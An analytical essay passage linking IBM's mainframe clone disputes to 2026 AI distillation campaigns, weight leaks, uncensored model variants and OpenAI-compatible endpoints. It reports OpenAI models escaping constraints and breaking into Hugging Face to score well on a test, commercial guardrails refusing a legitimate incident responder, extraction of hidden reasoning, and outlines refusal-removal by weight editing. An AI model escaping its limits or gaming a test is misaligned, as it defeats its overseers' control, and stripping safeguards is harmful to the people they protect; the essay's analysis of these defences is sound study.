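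The Commission closed the tying investigation in September 2011. Steinhauser (2011), in *IBM offers concession in EU antitrust case*, reported that it did so after investigating in depth and after T3, TurboHercules and a third company had withdrawn their complaints. The closure left IBM free to continue refusing, but the Commission did not rule that the refusal was lawful.

IBM did make concessions on maintenance in its *Formal Commitments* (2011). It promised independent repair firms spare parts and machine code updates for five years, including fixes for defects and safety problems. IBM had to hand over parts at its Dutch depot within two hours of a valid order. Repair firms could use the parts only to repair IBM mainframes, and each processor part only in one machine, identified by its serial number. The Commission thus made sure that IBM's customers could get repairs and fixes from someone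 else, but clone makers gained nothing. IBM denied that it was dominant or had done anything wrong.

### LzLabs

LzLabs, a Swiss company, tried to avoid the need for a licence to z/OS, IBM's mainframe operating system. Its software let customers run their old mainframe programs on ordinary computers without z/OS, so IBM could not stop them by refusing them a licence.

LzLabs needed to know exactly how IBM's software behaved, and its British subsidiary, Winsopia, had licensed that software in 2013. In March 2025 Judge O'Farrell held that Winsopia had broken the terms of its licence, and that LzLabs and its owner, John Moores, had unlawfully procured the breaches. The legal rights to observe, study and test a program did not give them a sufficient defence.

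The case shows that a contract can give the original developer some control over a copy even when the finished copy contains none of the developer's product. But the judgment did not prohibit every substitute for an IBM mainframe. A company that learned what it needed from public manuals would not have signed IBM's licence, so IBM would have had to rely on patents or copyright against it.

### Law, technology and cheaper machines

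IBM's control over the clones may have depended more on whether it had to license its software than on any change it made to its machines. The best evidence is Platform Solutions, which had a machine that ran z/OS until IBM blocked its sales by refusing licences. Amdahl had earlier survived IBM's new instructions and new architecture because its customers could always get MVS.

The order of events complicates this explanation.

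| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1995 | IBM leaves the European undertaking |
| 1996 | IBM signs a new information agreement with Amdahl |
| 2000 | Amdahl and Hitachi announce that they will leave the market |
| July 2001 | The last part of the 1956 decree ends |
| Early 2003 | IBM tells Platform Solutions that it is willing to license |
| May 2006 | IBM refuses |

Amdahl and Hitachi left while the decree was still in force. Its approaching end may have influenced them, since they knew the date and a new 64-bit machine would have earned most of its money after it. But they also faced the cost of designing that machine when IBM's cheaper chips had removed their old advantage. The law could require IBM to sell software to a clone maker's customers, but that did not ensure the clone was worth building. IBM did not refuse until five years after the decree ended, when only one small competitor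 was left.

A rival explanation is that the market had moved to cheaper machines, so it no longer mattered much whether IBM licensed its software. In 1996 the Department of Justice found considerable evidence of this. Mainframe prices per million instructions per second had fallen from $1.3 million in 1972 to under $50,000, and the prices of smaller computers were falling even faster. Most of the mainframe customers the Department interviewed were at least considering other kinds of computer for some of their work. It predicted that by 2001 IBM would be unlikely to have market power over any significant group of equipment customers.

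This explains why the government was willing to end the decree, and partly why nobody replaced Amdahl and Hitachi, but not why IBM fought Platform Solutions so hard. If customers could easily have moved to cheaper machines, IBM would have had little to gain by keeping one more competitor out. The Department's prediction also relied partly on competition from the clones, which disappeared before 2001.

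Platform Solutions claimed that the loss of this competition had made mainframes six times too expensive. By its figures, the price per million instructions per second fell from nearly $10 million in 1960 to $2,000 in 2000. The trend should then have brought it to $165 by 2006, but it fell only to $1,000. This projection is doubtful, because a fall from $10 million to $2,000 over 40 years is about 19 per cent a year. Six more years at that rate would give a price of about $560, which would make mainframes 1.8 times too expensive. The company may have projected the faster fall of the late 1990s, but that came partly from IBM's one-time switch to cheaper chips. Prices were probably higher without the clones, but by much less than Platform Solutions claimed.

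The licensing claim is therefore roughly half right. Clone makers needed access to IBM's software to survive, as Platform Solutions found, but Amdahl and Hitachi had that access and still left the market.

A refusal also works only against a copier who still needs something from the developer, and someone who has downloaded a model's weights does not. A company distilling a closed model needs the developer's service, at least until it has collected enough answers. The developer can try to cut that company off, but it first has to notice which customers are copying.

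## Field reports of AI models trained on a rival's answers

Distilling a closed model requires using the developer's service, so the developer can record the requests and answers. IBM had no such record, and learned that Hitachi had its workbooks only because a consultant called. During 2026 American developers published some of what they found in their records, and three US government agencies issued an advisory. Nearly all the accusations are against Chinese companies.

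### Anthropic's two reports

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not sell access to them in China. On 23 February 2026 it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access anyway and using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

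That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer working with an AI agent could get through in a few weeks. One such account would not look suspicious, so Anthropic searched for patterns across many of them. It found the same kind of request arriving tens of thousands of times, and groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent their requests at the same times. Usage also varied widely. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

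The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which is useful in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to build a restriction of its own choosing.

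Anthropic identified the laboratories from network addresses, from information attached to the requests, and in some cases from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

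By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories, and its counts were much higher. The table compares the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
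| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The figures cover periods too different in length to be ranked. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks average about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million a day over three months.

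Anthropic's earlier accusation against Alibaba covered 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. If both counts are right, Alibaba must have made between 122 million and 151 million exchanges from 6 June to the end of July, or 2.2 to 2.7 million a day. This is possible, since Anthropic put the peak at nearly 3 million a day, but Alibaba would have had to stay close to that peak for eight weeks. Anthropic may instead have found earlier traffic that it had missed the first time.

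Also, not all of the exchanges were training examples. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the systems it uses to develop its models. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from resellers that had recorded other people's conversations with Claude, so a count of SenseTime's own requests would understate how much it collected.

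Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers. Anthropic believes one of these customers was linked to the Chinese military and was analysing surveillance video of a single person. Such customers received Claude's refusals without knowing they came from Claude, but Anthropic's checks on users' identities covered only the account that relayed the request.

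### The joint advisory

In the same month the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of distilling American models. The agencies' joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), dates the activity from at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from the models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of the companies' AI development.

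The advisory does more than summarize Anthropic's reports. It includes StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. It also lists models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the lists contain several mistakes or oddities.

The most serious problem concerns dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, which it released in December 2024, and R1, which it released in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, both released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025. None of these four could have helped to train the original R1. DeepSeek updated both its models during 2025, and the agencies may have had the later versions in mind. Even so, nobody except Anthropic's testers could have collected answers from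 Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, so either the list or the end date is wrong.

Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so training on its answers requires no fraudulent account. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Anthropic's own report describes only one distillation case involving a Fable model, a failed attempt by Zhipu. The agencies may have had other evidence about Moonshot, or either they or Anthropic may be mistaken.

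The advisory calls DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 had already stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments, so people who quoted it as the full cost of the model were wrong.

These slips make the advisory a poor source on which model a company copied and when, though they do not make all of it false.

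### OpenAI, Google and the accused

The dispute is older than these reports. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, when DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, accused it of extracting reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden. Google had been showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models and quickly stopped, probably for fear that rivals would extract it too. In February 2026, according to Lawfare, Google and OpenAI joined Anthropic in accusing Chinese companies of coordinated campaigns.

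OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that the company first saw in early July. The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI called the activity "consistent with" distillation, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. OpenAI published a longer account of its defences on 20 November.

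Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a reply from the companies it accused. DeepSeek did respond to the older accusation about OpenAI, in material published with its R1 paper in the journal *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, it said, but it had not deliberately added such text. This explanation is plausible, since the web contained a lot of AI-generated text by then, but it does not address the claim that DeepSeek sent Claude 12 million requests in July 2026.

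The accused could also argue that everyone distils. Fortune (2026), covering the February accusations, asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate method, but objects to doing it without permission, in secret and on a very large scale.

The secrecy does not by itself prove distillation. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so even a programmer in Beijing who only wanted help with ordinary code would have to go through an intermediary. The advisory accuses MiniMax of using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work as well as for distillation. A false account shows that someone broke Anthropic's rules, but not what they did with the answers. The stolen payment cards and passwords that Anthropic says the intermediaries often used are harder to excuse.

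### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Current models usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. This text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers often hide it and show the customer a summary.

Suppose a customer asks a model to repair a program that sometimes crashes. The answer may be one changed line. The trace records which files the model read, which causes it ruled out, how it tested its guess, and where it went back to correct a mistake. A student model trained on the trace as well as the answer can learn a method for finding other faults, which the changed line alone does not show.

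The trace also gives the student much more to learn from. This kind of training has the student predict each word of an example in turn, and adjusts the student's weights according to how wrong each prediction was. A one-line answer might contain 20 words, while a trace can contain thousands.

A laboratory can train a model to reason without anyone else's traces. It can give the model many problems whose answers are easy to check, let it try each one repeatedly, and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. But this takes a lot of computing power, and it works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. Training on a few hundred thousand good traces can get a weaker model to that level.

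Anthropic tested how much the reasoning traces add, and Xu Chao reports the results in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports progress against distillation"). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults in open-source software, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The gap of 8.6 points is 43 problems, which means the student trained on the full reasoning had about 30 per cent fewer failures. With 500 problems, chance in the choice of problems would typically account for less than three points.

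The problems are public, so either student may have been trained on some of them, but that should have helped both. A bigger limitation is that Xu reports no score for the student before distillation. If it already scored 70 per cent, the summaries added almost nothing. If it scored 40 per cent, they provided most of the benefit, and a copier who could get only summaries would still do very well.

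OpenAI ran a similar comparison on computer security. The Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) ("Mass account bans are here") describes two students built on the same base model. One learned from exact reasoning traces and the other from the summaries and final answers that users normally see. The first generally scored higher on the security tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) adds that the advantage remained after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

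Both companies have an interest in this result, because it justifies hiding reasoning that their customers pay for. But two competitors found the same thing, and the copiers acted as if they agreed. Anthropic describes Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all making special efforts to collect reasoning, which they would have had little reason to do if the final answers had worked as well.

### The defences and what they cost

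In June 2026 the American think tank CNAS (2026) published an assessment of why existing defences were falling short. Account bans were an obvious weakness. Anthropic had observed in February that new accounts replaced banned ones, and that one network of intermediaries had run more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The newer defences are meant to make each account less useful to distillers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports "early evidence" that these defences had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to Xu, they work at three levels. Anthropic restricts how customers can reuse Claude's hidden reasoning in later requests. It runs classifiers, programs that look for and block attempts to extract that reasoning. It also penalises repeated attempts by lowering the account's usage limits and charging for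 blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, a fall of 90 to 99 per cent. This figure covers only reasoning. Someone who pays for Claude still receives the final answers and can still train on them.

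The remaining amount could still be useful. If Alibaba had got the reasoning from all 151 million of its exchanges, a 99 per cent cut would have left it with the reasoning from about 1.5 million, more than the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its own small versions of R1. Anthropic reported in September that, in its own research, distillation gave significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected. A large cut makes copying slower and more expensive, but the copy may still be good.

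Anthropic can also measure only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found a method it had not noticed, the measured amount would fall while the true amount stayed the same. Other distillers may have moved to another developer's models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's security skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because Zhipu's staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Anthropic therefore wants other developers to adopt similar defences.

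In a laboratory test, OpenAI had six AI models attack its own models and counted how often they obtained hidden reasoning. O'Shei reports that the success rate for reasoning from earlier requests fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a news item that an AI model wrote, reports that the rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. These are large improvements against the attacks that OpenAI tried, but human attackers with months to spare may come up with others.

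OpenAI also bans several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Xinzhiyuan. The bans show that the company is making an effort and that the attempts continue, but not how much the account owners had already collected.

Honest customers bear some of the burden. Xu reports that Anthropic's classifiers raise a false alarm less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If that is the share of legitimate requests they block, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked and would still have to pay for them. Some developers also had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic and considered the lost revenue meaningful.

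O'Shei, a blogger, has the more basic objection that customers who cannot read a model's reasoning may take longer to stop a faulty agent. Companies increasingly leave AI agents to do long tasks alone, and the written reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. He concedes that this reasoning is not always reliable. But if he is right, a measure that protects the developer from copying can make the original product less safe for its users. IBM's decision to withhold source code had a similar side effect on its ordinary customers.

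In the advisory, the agencies also advise developers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gets worse training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation may then rely on an altered answer, whereas one whose request is blocked by mistake at least knows about it.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on the requests themselves. Anthropic ran the service that received them, so it is unlikely to be badly wrong about receiving millions of similar requests from linked accounts.

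It is harder to be sure who sent the requests. The intermediaries mix traffic from many customers, and Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, and it describes the kind of evidence that could support them. But it has not published the underlying records, which also contain private information about customers. In the Hitachi case, by contrast, the FBI had the stolen workbooks, hundreds of hours of recordings and eventually a guilty plea.

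The accusers also have a lot to gain. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic used its February report to argue for limits on advanced chip exports to China, and OpenAI wants Congress to pass a law and tighten export controls. The three agencies work for a government trying to keep its country's lead over China. None of this makes the accusations false, and a company that only wanted publicity would probably not turn away so much revenue. But the accusers' interests are a good reason for someone with nothing to gain to check the evidence.

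Collecting answers is also different from training on them. The reports offer some evidence of training because several laboratories used Claude to build their distillation systems. SenseTime had it write the software that turned transcripts into training data, and then launch and monitor the training. Anthropic could therefore see some of what happened after the answers left its service. It names Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 as models that Alibaba trained partly on Claude's reasoning. For MiniMax, in February, Anthropic relied more on timing, which matched the company's public plans for new products.

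The case is weakest on how much distillation contributed to the finished models. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. The agencies went further, inferring from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the companies' work. But the amount a company collects is a poor measure of how much it learned. DeepSeek had the smallest count in the February report, less than 1 per cent of the total, yet it was already the best known of the three laboratories for the quality of its models.

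The share of a model's training text that came from a rival is also a poor measure of the rival's influence, because developers use such examples late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model's behaviour considerably. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of a rival's answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. Anthropic's two student models differed by 8.6 points although both had learned from the same teacher.

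Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests show that reasoning traces can improve a student model under controlled conditions. They do not show how much of Qwen's, Kimi's or R1's ability came from American models, because their developers also had their own data, engineers and reinforcement learning. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the rival's answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies have everything needed to do this for their own models, and a result that cleared them would be convincing only if they let outsiders check it.

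## Copied weights and copied interfaces in use today

A laboratory needs millions of requests and a supply of false accounts to distil Claude, but only one download to copy an open-weight model. On 27 July 2026 Moonshot AI, one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model and announced in *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day") that everyone could download and deploy it. If the accusation is true, those weights may contain some of what Moonshot's models learned from Claude's answers, and Anthropic cannot stop people from copying them by closing accounts.

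### Inside a downloaded model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026) ("Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3") gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per weight. Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December, has 1.1 trillion weights. TrustList's *Ergo launch* lists versions of 2.22 terabytes, 1.17 terabytes and 626 gigabytes, at roughly 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. Rounding weights to fewer bits, which engineers call quantization, reduces accuracy somewhat but lets the model run on cheaper hardware. Kimi K3 would fit on a two-terabyte disk, but to answer at a useful speed it needs about that much fast memory, spread over many specialised chips.

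The file is a long list of tensors, which are grids of numbers, each with a name and a size. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant thought a thief could work out much of a model's design from the names and sizes alone. Another guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. But he and a third participant expected that a thief who could reach the weights could usually reach the code too. People who download an open model don't have to work out its design. Amazon's page for Ergo on Hugging Face, the main public site for AI models, gives a few lines of Python that load the model with a standard library.

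Ergo's weights come in Safetensors, a format that holds numbers and their labels but no program. The file therefore can't check a licence, count its users or contact Amazon. Other people make the software that runs it, and Amazon can't switch that off either.

These models are capable enough for their developers' loss of control to matter. Amazon's (2026) comparison also lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and Large 4, from the French company Mistral, as open-weight models. On DeepSWE, a public programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On unpublished software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6. The unpublished tasks are probably the better guide to the gap between open and closed models, because no developer could have trained on them, though Amazon may have trained on similar ones. In June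 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the gap at about four months, according to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

### What stays on the developer's servers

An incident in July 2026 shows what a user gains and loses by running a downloaded model. TechCentral.ie (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face to look for information that would help them do well on a test. According to *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, a post on the blog of the security company ElcomSoft, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack using leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff complained that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

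Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware, and the model answered. GLM-5.2 is a different model, so it may have answered because its weights were trained to refuse less. But Hugging Face also no longer had to get past someone else's filter, which could block a victim's requests as if they came from an attacker. The missing safeguard helped a defender in this case, but an attacker could have downloaded the same model and run it without a filter too.

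A developer also can't repair a downloaded model. If Anthropic learns of a new way to trick Claude, it can change a filter on its servers and protect every customer at once. It can also retire a model. When it removed two Claude models from its API in 2026, applications that relied on them had to switch or stop working. Moonshot can do neither with downloaded copies of Kimi K3. It published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by early November (TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026)), and many users will move to the better model. Moonshot can influence what most people run this way, but people who prefer the old model can keep using it, including anyone who has already removed its refusals.

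### Leaks and thefts

Meta learned in 2023 that limited distribution is hard to enforce. It offered its Llama language model only to approved researchers, but within days someone had put the full model online. That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Hawley's office quoted the letter in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

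Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. In April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, but this change of policy did not affect the Llama copies people already had.

The word "leak" can also mean unauthorised access, which is much less permanent than a copy of the weights. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "leaked" in its headline but describes unauthorised access. Anthropic can end such access by closing the route, which it couldn't have done if the outsiders had copied the weights.

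Nobody knows how many stolen copies of model weights exist. As SecurityWeek pointed out, a developer might never notice a theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The small number of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

### Modified versions on public sites

People who download weights often change them and publish the result, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. By August 2025 Hugging Face had about two million models (*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, 2025). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of other models received 21 per cent of downloads from the site, models with a further round of general training 16 per cent, and quantized versions 4 per cent.

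Some modified models, which users call "uncensored", are advertised as refusing less. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7 per cent. The site had flagged 1,916 of them for adult or otherwise restricted content. Together, the 11,598 models had about 179 million downloads, an average of 15,461 each. Downloads varied widely between models. The tenth most popular had over 2.5 million, so the top ten had at least 14 per cent of the total. Download counts don't show how many people use the models, because automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly.

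In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study for the AI security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) searched Hugging Face for uncensored models, using keywords and the accounts of known producers. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, they found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies that had been compressed to run on ordinary computers.

People who make uncensored models use three main methods. Some fine-tune the model on examples that contain no refusals. Some merge it with another model that already refuses less. Others find a pattern in the model's internal activity that appears when it is about to refuse, and edit the weights to suppress it. This last method used to require a good understanding of how language models work, but in late 2025 a free program called Heretic reduced it to one typed command. Producers published about 89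 original uncensored models a month before Heretic, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months that followed. By early 2026 Heretic accounted for 54 per cent of new ones, so it explains most of the increase, but perhaps not all.

Garcia and colleagues argue that deleting an uncensored model achieves little, because other accounts have already copied it. On average, each original had 2.4 repackaged copies. But one producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and these had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to 1.9, and some models may have had no copies. Deletion could therefore still work for an obscure model, though it is unlikely to work for a popular one.

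Over 1,000 accounts produced uncensored models, but three accounts made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies. Hugging Face could slow the spread by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, Triangle104, had disappeared from the site by the time the study came out, but this would not have affected any of its 936 copies that people had already downloaded.

These figures have several weaknesses. Garcia and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the search results and did not check its work against human judgements. They searched only Hugging Face, so they missed Chinese sites such as ModelScope. They relied on publishers' descriptions to count the models and did not test how many dangerous requests each one would answer, though they cite an earlier study in which uncensored models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests. Of the models they counted, 41 per cent had only three to eight billion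 weights. Kimi K3 is at least 350 times as large, and removing a small model's safeguards doesn't give it dangerous knowledge that it lacked before.

The study also searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 1,643 software projects that used uncensored models. GPT-5 classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or for writing malware. The rest were mostly chatbots, security tools and document processors with possible legitimate uses.

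### How well developers guard closed weights

A developer that wants to avoid all this has to keep its weights secret. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels, which have become the usual way to discuss the problem. A developer at a given level could probably stop a certain kind of attacker.

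| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the company of one of the report's co-authors. The report's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and giving fewer people access to the weights.

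The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about two weeks, and someone might notice. Weights are also easier to protect than the IBM workbooks that Hitachi obtained, because IBM's engineers had to read the workbooks to do their jobs, while hardly anyone at an AI company needs a full copy of the weights.

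Companies don't always use this advantage. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though he expected this to become rarer. He also said that no developer's security level was public, so outsiders can't say with confidence how secure each one is.

Probably none of them has reached SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls for AI data centres, with the goal of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. The Mythos incident is also discouraging, because it involved a lucky guess rather than a sophisticated attack. But a company may guard the file of weights much better than the service that runs them, so the incident is only indirect evidence about weight theft.

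### Muffett's objection

Alec Muffett, a security engineer, thinks trying to secure model weights is futile. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he calls RAND's advice good security practice but "utterly useless in the real world" for something as important as the leading models. He compares the weights to the source code of Unix, AT&T's operating system. AT&T let universities read the code under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored the terms and, from about 1975, copied and hoarded the code. In about 1995 Linux, a free system with published source code, became a serious replacement for Unix, and most commercial versions of Unix died out.

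He thinks AI is going the same way, but faster. Less than two years after the Llama leak, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers for fun. He concludes that a company should publish its work and stay ahead by improving it faster than anyone else.

Muffett argues both that secrets leak and that a secret loses its value when someone publishes an equally good substitute. His AI example supports only the second argument, because DeepSeek chose to publish its 671-billion-weight model. The Unix code leaked easily because AT&T had given it to many universities that needed to read it, but a developer of a closed model doesn't have to give its weights to any customer.

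The comparison works better for the ideas behind a model than for its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, that a company can keep weights on secured servers, but methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An employee can accidentally reveal a method at a conference. They still think companies can reduce such leaks considerably, though the highest levels of security would require restricting researchers' travel and communication.

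The main reply to Muffett is that delay has value even if the secret eventually gets out. By his own dates, a free replacement for Unix arrived about 20 years after Unix was first copied. Hitachi paid for IBM's secrets mainly to save a few months. A thief who took the best closed AI weights would erase their lead of about four months over open models. If the stolen model were good at finding weaknesses in software, those months would matter for safety as well as profit. The developer could have used them to let the owners of important software find and fix weaknesses with the model before the thief could exploit them.

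But this benefit doesn't last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model takes one eighth of the computing power after two years, even if nobody steals anything. Muffett is therefore probably right that no developer can keep a capability to itself for long. He is less convincing on whether a developer should try to do so for a few months, because his advice is about how to lead a market, and a company might lead the market by publishing everything and still publish something dangerous.

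### Compatible endpoints

A compatible endpoint copies only the format of requests and answers, and setting one up takes only two commands, according to Ergo's page on Hugging Face. The first installs vLLM, a free program that runs language models, and the second starts vLLM with Ergo. The computer then accepts requests through what the page calls an "OpenAI-compatible API".

Suppose a company has software that sends contracts to an OpenAI model for a summary. To use Ergo instead, it changes three settings.

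| Part of the request | To OpenAI | To Ergo on the company's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Address | OpenAI's server | The company's machine |
| Path | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/v1/chat/completions` |
| Password | The company's OpenAI key | Any key the company sets, or none |
| Model | The name of an OpenAI model | `Amazon-FMR/Ergo` |
| Message | "Summarise this contract" and the text | The same |

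The reply also has a fixed form, with the summary, the model's name, a token count, and a code for why the model stopped writing. The company's software can read the reply without changes.

OpenAI's format doesn't require the new operator to check anything. OpenAI's filters and monitoring work after a request arrives and before the answer is returned, and the two commands on Ergo's page set up nothing of the kind. The format includes a stop code for answers that a filter has cut short, but an operator with no filter never sends that code, and the customer's software works just as well without it.

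A mainframe buyer had reason to complain if a clone failed to enforce its storage keys, but a customer using a copied model has little reason to complain about missing filters and may have chosen the endpoint because it has none.

The customer also can't tell from the format which model answered, because the operator fills in the model's name. Moonshot and DeepSeek could therefore relay requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, without their customers noticing.

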